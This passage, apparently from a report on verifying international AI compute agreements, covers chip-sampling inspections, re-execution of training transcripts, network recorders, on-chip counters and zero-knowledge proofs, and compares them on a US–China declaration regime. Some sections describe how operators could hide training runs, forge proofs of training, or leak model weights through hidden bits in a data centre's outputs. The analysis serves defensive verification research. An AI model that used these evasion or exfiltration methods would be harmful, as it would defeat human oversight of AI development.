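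Such a team could check both quantities reasonably well. It could draw random jobs from the allocation records, ask the people who ran them what each job was for, and compare the total compute in the records with the cloud providers' invoices. It could also regrade a random sample of research work. If the true share were 26%, a sample of 200 pieces of work would usually give an estimate between 20% and 32%, which is precise enough to rule out 1% or 50%. The team would still depend on the company for a complete log, and it might never learn of work done elsewhere.

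The evaluators' independence is also open to doubt, because the companies choose them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that evaluators haven't received all the access they were promised, since companies still have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic considers compute and training commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An embedded evaluator might therefore see the figures a pacing agreement needs but be unable to publish them.

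Companies have reasons to overstate or understate these numbers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI starts improving itself. A high automation figure would please investors who believe this, while a low one would keep regulators from stepping in.

There doesn't seem to be an independent series of measurements for either quantity. Outsiders regularly publish what models can do, but the figures for how a company divides its compute and how much of its research is led by AI come from the company itself. METR's assessment covers one company at one point in time. Fist and colleagues say that companies are required to disclose almost none of the relevant information. They want companies to publish their progress in automating research voluntarily, and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk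 management and incident reports. Embedded evaluators could start a series by repeating the same measurements every few months, if companies let them publish the results.

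## Detailed checks of training runs

Compute accounting works only if the workloads in an operator's ledger really took place, and the same is true of an evaluator's review of a company's allocation records. To check that they did, a verifier needs information from inside the computation. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out the best-known plan for getting this information without making developers reveal their models. Inspectors would use a registry of chip owners to select a random sample of AI chips, then check that none of them had worked on a forbidden training run.

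### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds only some of them, called a shard. The shards change at every training step. In Shavit's scheme, a check goes as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies its shard to the developer's own storage. It also computes a hash of the shard, which is a short code that practically no other data would produce, and keeps the hash where the developer can't change it.
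2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the training data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply the matching shard and the transcript of the run that it came from.
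5. The verifier re-executes parts of the transcript to see whether they lead to the snapshot. If they do, it checks whether the run obeyed the rules.

A shard identifies a run because it has so many possible values, far more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ even if every weight were rounded to a single bit. A shard doesn't indicate how big its run was, so developers need transcripts for small runs too.

The chips could send their hashes to the verifier over the internet, but an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's security. Shavit argues that such an attack usually damages the chip in ways an inspector would notice. A developer that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can remove the storage from a server and ship the rest to a neutral site for inspection.

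### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a hidden run uses 1% of an owner's chips and that each of those chips has logged a snapshot. If inspectors check 300 random chips, the probability that at least one of them belongs to the run is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

At the site with 100,000 H100s in the earlier example, a hidden run on 1,000 chips would do about 1% of the site's computing. It would be hard to detect from a total with a 5% error. Sampling works better because a single snapshot from the hidden run is evidence of that run, however much other work the site is doing.

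Some chips in the run may not have logged anything yet. Shavit's full formula allows for this. In a slightly simplified form, the number of chips to inspect is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - q\,(1 - e^{-fT})\right)},$$

where $p$ is the desired probability of success, $q$ is the share of chips in the hidden run, $f$ is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and $T$ is the number of days between inspections. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, about 95% of the chips in a run would have logged at least one. The verifier would then need to inspect 314 chips for a 95% chance of success, instead of 299.

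The share of an owner's chips that a training run needs depends on the size of the run and how many chips the owner has. Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

| Training run | Size (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
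| PaLM (2022) | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Hypothetical model, 280 billion parameters | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Hypothetical model, 1 trillion parameters | $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | 60 | 6,020 |

The figures assume that the chips work at peak speed, which is cautious because a less efficient run would need more chips and be easier to find. A violator gains little by stretching a run over more months, because although the run would need fewer chips, inspectors would have more chances to sample them. This gives sampling an advantage over satellite searches, whose main weakness is slow runs at small sites, but only for chips in the registry.

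Shavit estimates that looking for training runs of about $10^{25}$ FLOP worldwide would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each checks 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate was meant for several years ahead and assumes a world chip stock equivalent to 30 million H100s, which the world has probably already passed. At 40 million, the same arithmetic gives about 310 inspectors. Lowering the threshold to $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in one of the proposed agreements, would raise that to about 3,100.

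A snapshot from early in a run doesn't show that the run broke the limit, because the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore only promises to catch runs of at least twice the limit, although a verifier can correct for this by setting the detection threshold at half the limit. If several owners might pool their chips, the verifier has to treat those chips as a single stock, which requires more inspections.

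Chips without the logging firmware are a bigger gap. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Newer ones may run climate models or other work that isn't AI, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for the firmware to distinguish this from training. He would exempt some chips, so the scheme couldn't be used to verify anything about them. The firmware would also have to locate the weights in memory, which different programs store in different places. A state might also suspect that the chipmaker had helped a rival disable the logging.

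### Re-executing a run

The last step of Shavit's scheme builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which describes a method meant to help developers prove that a disputed model is theirs. The developer shows a transcript that only the party that trained the model should have. The verifier checks that the initial weights look random, re-executes a few segments between checkpoints, and accepts results that come close enough to the saved weights.

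The resources needed for these checks depend on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained for about a million steps, and its weights fill about 810 GB. If 1% of the segments between checkpoints are false, re-executing 300 random segments has a 95% chance of catching at least one, by the same arithmetic as before.

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for the weights | Compute for 300 segments, as a share of training |
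|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 petabytes | 30% |
| 100 | 8 petabytes | 3% |
| 10 | 81 petabytes | 0.3% |

The storage column is too low because it leaves out the numbers saved for the optimiser (the part of the program that updates the weights). A verifier can avoid most of the storage by asking questions during the run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, would have the developer keep only the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes for a model of this size. To check an older step, a verifier would need the developer to recreate it from a saved checkpoint.

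#### Results that vary

Repeating the same training steps rarely gives exactly the same weights, even when both runs are done honestly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in whichever order the partial results arrive, and the small differences grow as training continues.

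Jia and colleagues found that their method worked despite this variation. But accepting approximate matches also makes forgery somewhat easier. The alternative is to make the chips add in a fixed order. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did this while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, training slowed by 1.6% with passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with passages of 8,192 tokens.

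Frontier runs may be harder to check. They often split individual layers of a model among the chips in a server, and the only settings that made the resulting exchange of data repeatable slowed that exchange by 64–89%. The researchers think this would usually have little effect on total training time, because chips can compute while they exchange data. They also think better software could remove most of the slowdown. They haven't tested either claim on a frontier run.

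Hardware faults would also make some honest segments fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one undetected error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Over Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours, that would be about 300 to 3,000 errors. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, between 3% and 27% of the segments would contain at least one. Some errors may be harmless, but a verifier who demanded an exact match would have to expect failures from an honest developer. The proposal lists the task of distinguishing such faults from deliberate changes as an open problem.

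#### Forged transcripts

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers have found ways to forge proofs with little work. Jia and colleagues had earlier argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model.

A treaty verifier also faces a stronger opponent than the model thief Jia and colleagues had in mind. A thief doesn't have the model's real transcript and has no reason to spend more on a forgery than the model cost to train, while a state that breaks a treaty has the real transcript and might be willing to spend twice that. The verifier needs what Shavit calls a proof of training transcript, and Shavit expects that a method both efficient and hard to fool may be a long way off.

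He suggests several ways to make forgery harder. The verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. It can also require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. This would stop an operator from declaring one long run as several short ones, which compute accounting can't detect. The developer can also log a hash of its data and settings before training, which would commit it to them before it knows which snapshots the chips will take.

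That last measure doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the developer commit to the random seeds instead, so that a verifier could regenerate the model's attempts at each problem. They haven't worked this out in detail.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed two of the missing tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. One requires the developer to commit to its random seed before training. The other relies on a model temporarily doing unusually well on data it has just seen. This improvement should be missing if a transcript lists a passage that the model never trained on. In experiments, the methods caught every known attack on proof-of-learning, as well as other attacks.

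This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about unpublished attacks, and a state would have years to look for one. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool re-execution as an unsolved problem.

### Recorders on the network

A recorder on the network can give the verifier evidence that doesn't come from the chips or the developer. It can be placed on the links between chips, where it captures data such as the gradients that groups of chips exchange during training, or at the edge of the data centre, where it records what goes in and out. It would normally pass on only hashes of this data, which the verifier can use later to check that the data the operator hands over is the original.

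Both sides need to trust the recording device, because an operator who tampered with it could make it miss important traffic, and a verifier who did so could make it send the operator's secrets abroad. Baker and colleagues propose that both parties vet the recorders, which could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

Vetting may not be enough. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey of ways to check how a chip was designed and made, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. Their own design, from June 2026, therefore avoids any processor that both sides must trust. ("I/O" means input and output.)

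Their device sits at the edge of the data centre, at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted. Someone could hide messages in the technical details in each packet's header, such as port numbers, so the device first replaces the details that the operator could freely choose with random numbers. It also releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message. To produce the random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

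The device then hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier along an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can check that only hashes are leaving. Other splitters let each side watch the parts of the device that the other side supplied, and neither side can interfere with what the other sees.

Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The operator has to bring the original data to a secure cluster, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the recorded output. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

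The design mainly concerns data centres that answer customers' questions. It doesn't stop anyone from training a model inside, but aims to make it very hard to get the model out unnoticed. Its weak point is again the variation between runs. If the verifier has to accept small differences in a model's answers, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak

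$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

A one-terabyte model would leak in less than three days. Repeating the computation exactly would close this gap, and this is probably easier when running a model than when training one. Cankaya and colleagues report that many programs for running models already give identical results on the same hardware with the same settings.

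So far the researchers have tested the idea only in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. They argue that existing equipment can do most of the jobs at high speed, and that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. That seems plausible. They also want security specialists to attack the design. Its guarantees would fail if the building contained another communication channel, such as a hidden radio.

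### Counting operations inside the chip

An on-chip counter would measure the aggregate number of operations directly. This would avoid the need to convert energy to operations, which is the worst problem with power meters. But the counter needs access to the inside of the chip, so it raises many of the same questions of trust as the detailed checks.

An H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest approach but also the weakest, because they were designed for finding faults. Software can reach them through the firmware, which makes them a poor basis for a counter that the chip's owner must not be able to tamper with.

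He also describes a proposal to spread about 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. Each would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and would block essential parts of the chip without a valid licence. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of the circuits, but they would be exposed all over the chip, with no single protective casing.

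A third approach, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a separate guarantee processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data that enter or leave the chip pass through this processor. It could count operations without counting the same work twice, or check a more complicated rule and report only whether the chip had complied with it. A single processor is easier to protect than thousands of small circuits, but anyone who broke into it would defeat the whole scheme. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip.

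Even a perfect operation counter, like a cloud bill, wouldn't show what the operations were for. A simple counter would also include repeated calculations, so its total could be well above a model's official training compute.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they had started in 2026, they would have finished between late 2031 and 2034. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect chips reliable enough for verification to take six to ten years.

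An expiring licence would also let its issuer switch off a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. An agreement that requires only a count could omit the off switch.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the input data. The developer first publishes a commitment, such as a hash, that fixes the weights and data, then computes a proof that anyone can check in a few seconds or less. The verifier doesn't need to trust a chip, a recorder or a shared cluster, so in principle this would be the ideal way to check a rival's training run.

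The problem with proving each step of a training run is the cost. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a system called VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes on a data centre GPU to prove one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. This is also an easy case, because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. At the same ratio, proving every step of a $100 million training run would cost about $100 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that puts the ratio about 500 times higher.

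Xia and colleagues explain why these proofs are so computationally demanding. AI chips are fast because they do rough arithmetic on short numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic, often on numbers 256 bits long. A proof must also cover every intermediate result, and these total about 2.9 terabytes for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The step fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

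Earlier work had the same difficulty with much smaller models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training. A later system, Kaizen, was meant to make proofs over many training steps practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier.

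Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove the finished model's test score instead of its training. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The main operations take 41–59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training took. This could help enforce a rule that every model must pass a safety test. It can't be used to check a compute threshold, because the auditor can't tell from a good score how many operations went into the model.

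#### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that zero-knowledge proofs could verify the training of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B while slowing the training by only 2–10%. The developer would commit to its data, initial weights and model design before training. During the run, its chips would hash some of the intermediate results, and a recorder would hash the traffic between servers. The verifier would then challenge the developer to prove randomly chosen, usually very small, pieces of the computation.

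Most of the saving comes from this sampling. To check a large table of results, the verifier picks 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all the chosen ones are right is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

Sampling cuts the computation needed to prove a full training step by a factor of about 82,000. Even so, proving a step that takes seconds to run would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. The plan therefore includes only ten full-step proofs, along with about 10,000 tiny ones that take 20 seconds each and some of intermediate size. The researchers estimate that the proofs would cost $326,000 in total, or about a third of a per cent of a $100 million training budget. The slowdown in training would come mainly from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order.

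For a compute threshold, the checks could be even simpler. The commitments would fix the size of the model, and the recorder could count the training steps from the regular exchanges between servers. A few further challenges would make it hard to hide a large amount of extra data. The researchers estimate that this would cost $15,000–25,000 per run. If it worked, a verifier would have a training total that doesn't depend on trusting the developer, which none of the aggregate checks can provide.

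The evidence is far behind the ambition.

| | Demonstrated | Aim of the 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | One fine-tuning step | Random parts of a whole pre-training run |
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters and above |
| Arithmetic | A fixed-point approximation | The chip's own arithmetic |
| Cost | About 1,000 times the step | 2–10% of training, plus about 0.3% for proofs |

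The researchers' main measurement, the slowdown on eight H100s, tests repeatable training and involves no proofs. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in a chip's own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters. The researchers call producing one the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They hope to have a working version in about 36 months, around mid-2029.

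The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several sites, all of which frontier developers increasingly use. It covers only declared runs, so a verifier would still need a chip registry and a way to find unregistered chips.

### What could leak, and how ready the schemes are

Apart from Ansari's rating of on-chip metering, the maturity ratings in the table follow from what researchers have built and tested so far.

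| Scheme | What the verifier learns | What could leak | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots with chip inspections | Which declared run a sampled chip worked on | Details of the site and hardware | Needs research and development |
| Re-execution | Whether a run's record holds up, and which rules the run obeyed | Weights, data and code, if the cluster that repeats the work isn't secure | Near term with a cooperative developer; needs research and development against a forger |
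| Recorder at the edge of a data centre | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Customers' questions and answers, during later checks | Near term for the device; needs research and development for exact repetition |
| On-chip counter | How many operations a chip did | How busy the owner's chips are | Needs research and development |
| Guarantee processor | Whether a chip obeyed a rule | Anything that enters or leaves the chip, if the processor has a back door | Needs research and development |
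| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Whether a declared run followed its declared procedure | The number of layers and the rough size of the model | Needs research and development |

The hashes reveal very little. The greatest risk of a leak is in the cluster that repeats the work, because the developer has to load its real weights and data onto it. Shavit calls this a trusted cluster. It would have no connection to the outside world and would release only the results of the checks. Snapshots, re-execution and the recorder at the edge of the data centre all depend on a cluster like this.

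The verifier's cluster could be fairly small. Re-executing 3% of Llama's training would take about 925,000 H100-hours, or roughly 430 H100s for 90 days. But the cluster would need chips that behave like the developer's, and both sides would have to agree that nobody had tampered with them, which Shavit expects to be difficult. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the verifier could use identical chips without trusting them, by placing recorders around them to control what goes in and out. If that worked, the developer could supply the chips.

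## Aggregate and detailed checks compared on one US–China agreement

How well these checks would work depends on what an agreement requires. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the national security website War on the Rocks, describes an agreement simple enough to test them on. The United States and China would each declare in advance, and let the other monitor, any training run that used more than a set number of operations on covered chips (the types listed in the agreement). An undeclared or unmonitored run above that threshold would be a violation.

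Domestic law in each country would require developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the two states would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

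Neither side would have to train less, but each would get warning of the other's large runs. Daley thinks this could appeal to both only while neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to announce its progress. He assumes that both governments want the agreement and asks what verifying it would involve.

The verifier has to know whether declared runs are as large as declared, whether any other large runs took place at declared sites, and whether there are undeclared sites. It doesn't have to find out what a model can do or whether it passed a safety test.

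Daley does not specify the threshold. If it were $10^{26}$ FLOP, the level in California's and New York's laws, a 90-day training run at the threshold would take about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents, the United States probably holds around 30 million of them and China around 4 million.

### What the aggregate checks would catch

A site with 32,000 H100s draws about 40 MW, well above the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can find a data centre that nobody is hiding. The verifier would therefore probably know about most sites where a violation could happen within a few months. But a patient violator could use 10,000 chips for 290 days, at about the smallest site satellites can find, and an owner who disguised the building might keep a larger site hidden. A chip count wouldn't rule out such sites either, because 10,000 chips are 0.025% of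 the world's stock and public estimates leave around a million unaccounted for.

The chip count is more useful at declared sites, where it lets the verifier ignore the small ones. Fewer than about 1,600 H100s can't do $10^{26}$ operations in a year, even at their peak 8-bit speed. For larger sites, the verifier needs meters and a ledger. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an undeclared run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would be about a third of the site's computation over 90 days. An error of 5% or even 20% in the site total couldn't hide a gap that large. But the operator could make the totals balance by adding a false ledger entry, such as a chatbot service that never ran.

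Aggregate checks are also weak near the threshold. If a developer used $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and reported $9 \times 10^{25}$, the difference would be within the ordinary error of the estimates. A verifier with an independent electricity meter might catch a report that was too low by a factor of three.

These checks would show each side where the other's AI chips are, how many it has and how heavily it uses them. According to Daley, a rival could learn from such information how quickly a state can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national security work. Military clusters are probably the hardest part, since leaving them out of a registry would create an obvious gap and including them would give the rival a list of targets.

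### What the detailed checks would add

Re-execution could expose the invented chatbot service. If the false entry covers a third of the site's chip-hours and inspectors repeat ten hours of chip time chosen at random from the ledger, the chance that at least one of the ten comes from the false entry is

$$1 - 0.68^{10} \approx 98\%.$$

Such a small number of checks is enough because the meters fix the total, so an operator hiding a run would have to invent a great deal of work to account for it. Without the meters, the operator could leave the run out of the ledger, and inspectors who re-executed the remaining entries would find nothing wrong. The two kinds of check are therefore much stronger together than either is alone, at least at a declared site.

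Shavit's snapshots don't depend on the ledger. At this threshold, they would require about 31,000 chip inspections a year worldwide. Inspectors who visited that many registered chips would also notice if some were missing. If 10,000 of China's 4 million chips had been moved to a hidden site, about 1,200 random visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, as long as nobody could move chips back in time for the visit.

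Detailed checks can't find chips that never entered the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden capacity decides whether verification succeeds, because otherwise inspectors monitor only the computing that a state chooses to show them. They add that the search matters most when an agreement begins. If every new chip went to a known site from then on, the state couldn't replace its hidden chips as they aged.

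#### Whether the warning would come in time

The agreement is meant to give warning, so a check that finds a violation late has mostly failed. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s and about three days on a million. A quarterly audit could easily come after the developer has finished and copied the model. Shavit's inspection numbers are also based on catching a run within 30 days of its end.

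Daley therefore wants evidence that arrives during training, a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious result, and penalties that increase in steps, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Some of the proposed protections against spying would delay that evidence. For example, Baker and colleagues' power meters would have no internet connection, so the verifier would get no readings until an inspector arrived.

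The table compares the main checks at a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

| Check | Question answered | Error or detection floor | Access needed | Information exposed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggregate** | | | | | |
| Recalculating declared totals | Is the declaration consistent? | Often a factor of 2; misses a consistent lie | The developer's own figures | Size of the model, data and cluster | Deployable now |
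| Satellite images | Are there undeclared sites? | About 10 MW if nobody hides the site | None | Nothing that a rival can't already photograph | Deployable now |
| Chip registry and visits | Are any chips missing? | About a million chips with public data; far fewer with factory records | Factories and data centres | Size and location of each state's stock | Visits now; registry near term |
| Meters and ledger | Does declared work account for the site's computing? | 5% of the site's total would be a good result; untested | Declared sites | Timing and scale of the work | Meters now; converting energy to operations needs research and development |
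| Network limits | Could these chips do a large training run? | Weak for reinforcement learning | Network equipment | Layout of the cluster | Near term |
| **Detailed** | | | | | |
| Snapshots | Did a sampled chip work on an undeclared run? | About 31,000 inspections a year for a 90% chance | Random chips with secure firmware | Details of sites and hardware | Needs research and development |
| Re-execution | Did the declared work take place? | Depends on the sample; forgery is an open problem | Weights, data and code in a sealed cluster | Pass or fail, or everything if the seal breaks | Near term with a cooperative developer; needs research and development against a forger |
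| Zero-knowledge proof | Did a declared run follow its declared procedure? | Very small in theory | Commitments and a network recorder | Rough size of the model | Needs research and development |

### How the threshold changes the answer

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on training compute. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would both ban training runs above $10^{27}$ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a "pause button" for AI, put the limit at $10^{25}$. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put it at $10^{24}$. Under their proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI progress but keep today's safe applications.

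The next table shows what the verifier must do at each level. A site counts as ignorable if it couldn't reach the limit in a year even at its chips' peak 8-bit speed. The hidden run lasts 290 days at 40% utilisation. The last column scales Shavit's inspection numbers up to 40 million chips.

| Limit (FLOP) | Proposed by | H100s for a 90-day run | Ignorable site | Share of the world's chips in a hidden run | Chip inspections a year |
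|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 320,000 | Under 16,000 H100s | 0.25% | 3,100 |
| $10^{26}$ | None of the four | 32,000 | Under 1,600 | 0.025% | 31,000 |
| $10^{25}$ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | Under 160 | 0.0025% | 310,000 |
| $10^{24}$ | Scher and colleagues | 320 | Under 16 | 0.00025% | 3.1 million |

At a threshold of $10^{27}$ FLOP, aggregate checks could provide most of the verification. A hidden site would need about 100 MW even for a slow run, and a site that size is difficult to conceal. At a declared site with a million H100s, a 5% error would take about 19 months to add up to enough compute for a forbidden run. Inspectors would still have to re-execute a few ledger entries, but about three people could do the 3,100 chip inspections needed each year, by Shavit's estimate of what one inspector can do.

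At $10^{25}$, by contrast, a slow run fits in a 1 MW building that satellites can't reliably pick out, and at a site with 100,000 H100s the meters' error is larger than the run. The verifier would have to rely on the registry, detailed checks and people willing to talk, and most of the detailed checks aren't ready.

At $10^{24}$ operations, looking for individual runs seems hopeless. Scher and colleagues instead propose that states move their AI chips into monitored facilities, with monitoring starting at 16 H100s. This threshold is consistent with the $10^{24}$ figure because 16 H100s need about a year to do that many operations at their peak 8-bit speed. An inspector who found a larger cluster outside these facilities would have found a violation without measuring what the chips had computed. This makes the evidence much simpler to interpret, but the states would have to accept far more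 control over their chips than in Daley's agreement.

A ban is an imperfect comparison for an agreement that only requires declarations. Both Aguirre and Miotti's group would require licences from $10^{25}$ FLOP, a hundredth of their ban thresholds. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring runs at $10^{22}$ FLOP, which three H100s could reach in about 90 days. If the reference agreement used thresholds this low, it would be harder to verify than the corresponding ban.

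The agreement is meant to prevent strategic surprise, so a high threshold that covered only the largest training runs would be enough at first, and $10^{26}$ or $10^{27}$ seems reasonable. As algorithms improved, the two states would have to lower the threshold or accept less warning. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities without another training run.

Limits on a cluster's speed could help with the largest training runs. Miotti and colleagues would cap clusters at $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, and Aguirre would cap them at $10^{20}$. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the lower cap would take about eight years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP, and one at the higher cap would take about 290 days. To check such a cap, the verifier has to count the chips and see how they are connected, but it doesn't have to know how heavily they were used.

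### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections on the ground, which could also serve as cover for spying. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

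No seismologist had calculated that three or seven was the right number of inspections. If a country had 50 unexplained tremors a year and a bomb had caused one of them, three random inspections would find it 6% of the time and seven would find it 14% of the time. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would have a better chance. But a government couldn't use seismology to decide what chance of detection was good enough.

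Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general explanation of such failures in 2020. A state needs enough access to its rival to see whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses for the state to exploit in a later war. In symbols, an agreement needs some level of access $a$ with

$$a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max},$$

where $a_{\min}$ is the least that would satisfy the verifier and $a_{\max}$ is the most that the inspected party can tolerate. In 1963 Washington's minimum was seven and Moscow's maximum was three, so no number of inspections would have worked.

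The gap tends to be wider when forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building. Daley illustrates this with Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed in place and built for one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and an inspector may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons. AI clusters are somewhere in between, because they are easy to find but may serve customers, researchers and spies on the same day.

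Equal access would also give China less assurance than the United States. By Shavit's arithmetic, a 90% chance of catching a $10^{26}$ FLOP run takes about 3,100 inspections a year in China and 23,000 in the United States, because a run of a given size uses a smaller share of the larger American stock. If each side allowed 3,100, the United States would have a 90% chance of catching a Chinese run, but China would have only about a 26% chance of catching an American one. China would therefore have good reason to demand more inspections than it granted, and the US Senate would probably object.

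Opponents of an agreement can also exploit the question of how much detection is enough. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley draws on, describes the argument over decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable, while supporters emphasised how difficult decoupling would be. The same argument could easily arise over hidden data centres of 10,000 chips, where the evidence is at least as uncertain.

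### Does better analysis reveal more secrets?

Daley agrees that better technology can let states verify more while seeing less, as optimists hope. But he points out that the AI systems that find a forbidden run in monitoring data can also find other things in it, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn later by running better software on old data. If the inspected state shares less as a result, the verifier becomes less certain and asks for more access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

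Decent evidence supports the first part of this argument. In the MIT Supercloud experiments, software could usually use power draw and similar readings to identify which neural network a job was training. An agreement that collected such readings to detect training runs might therefore also collect clues about model design.

Even the declaration gives something away. If a state declares a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP and its rival guesses that the developer used the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Llama 3.1, about 38.5 to 1, then

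$$P \approx \sqrt{\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 38.5}} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{11}.$$

The rival would estimate 660 billion active parameters. Doubling the assumed ratio would lower the estimate only to about 470 billion.

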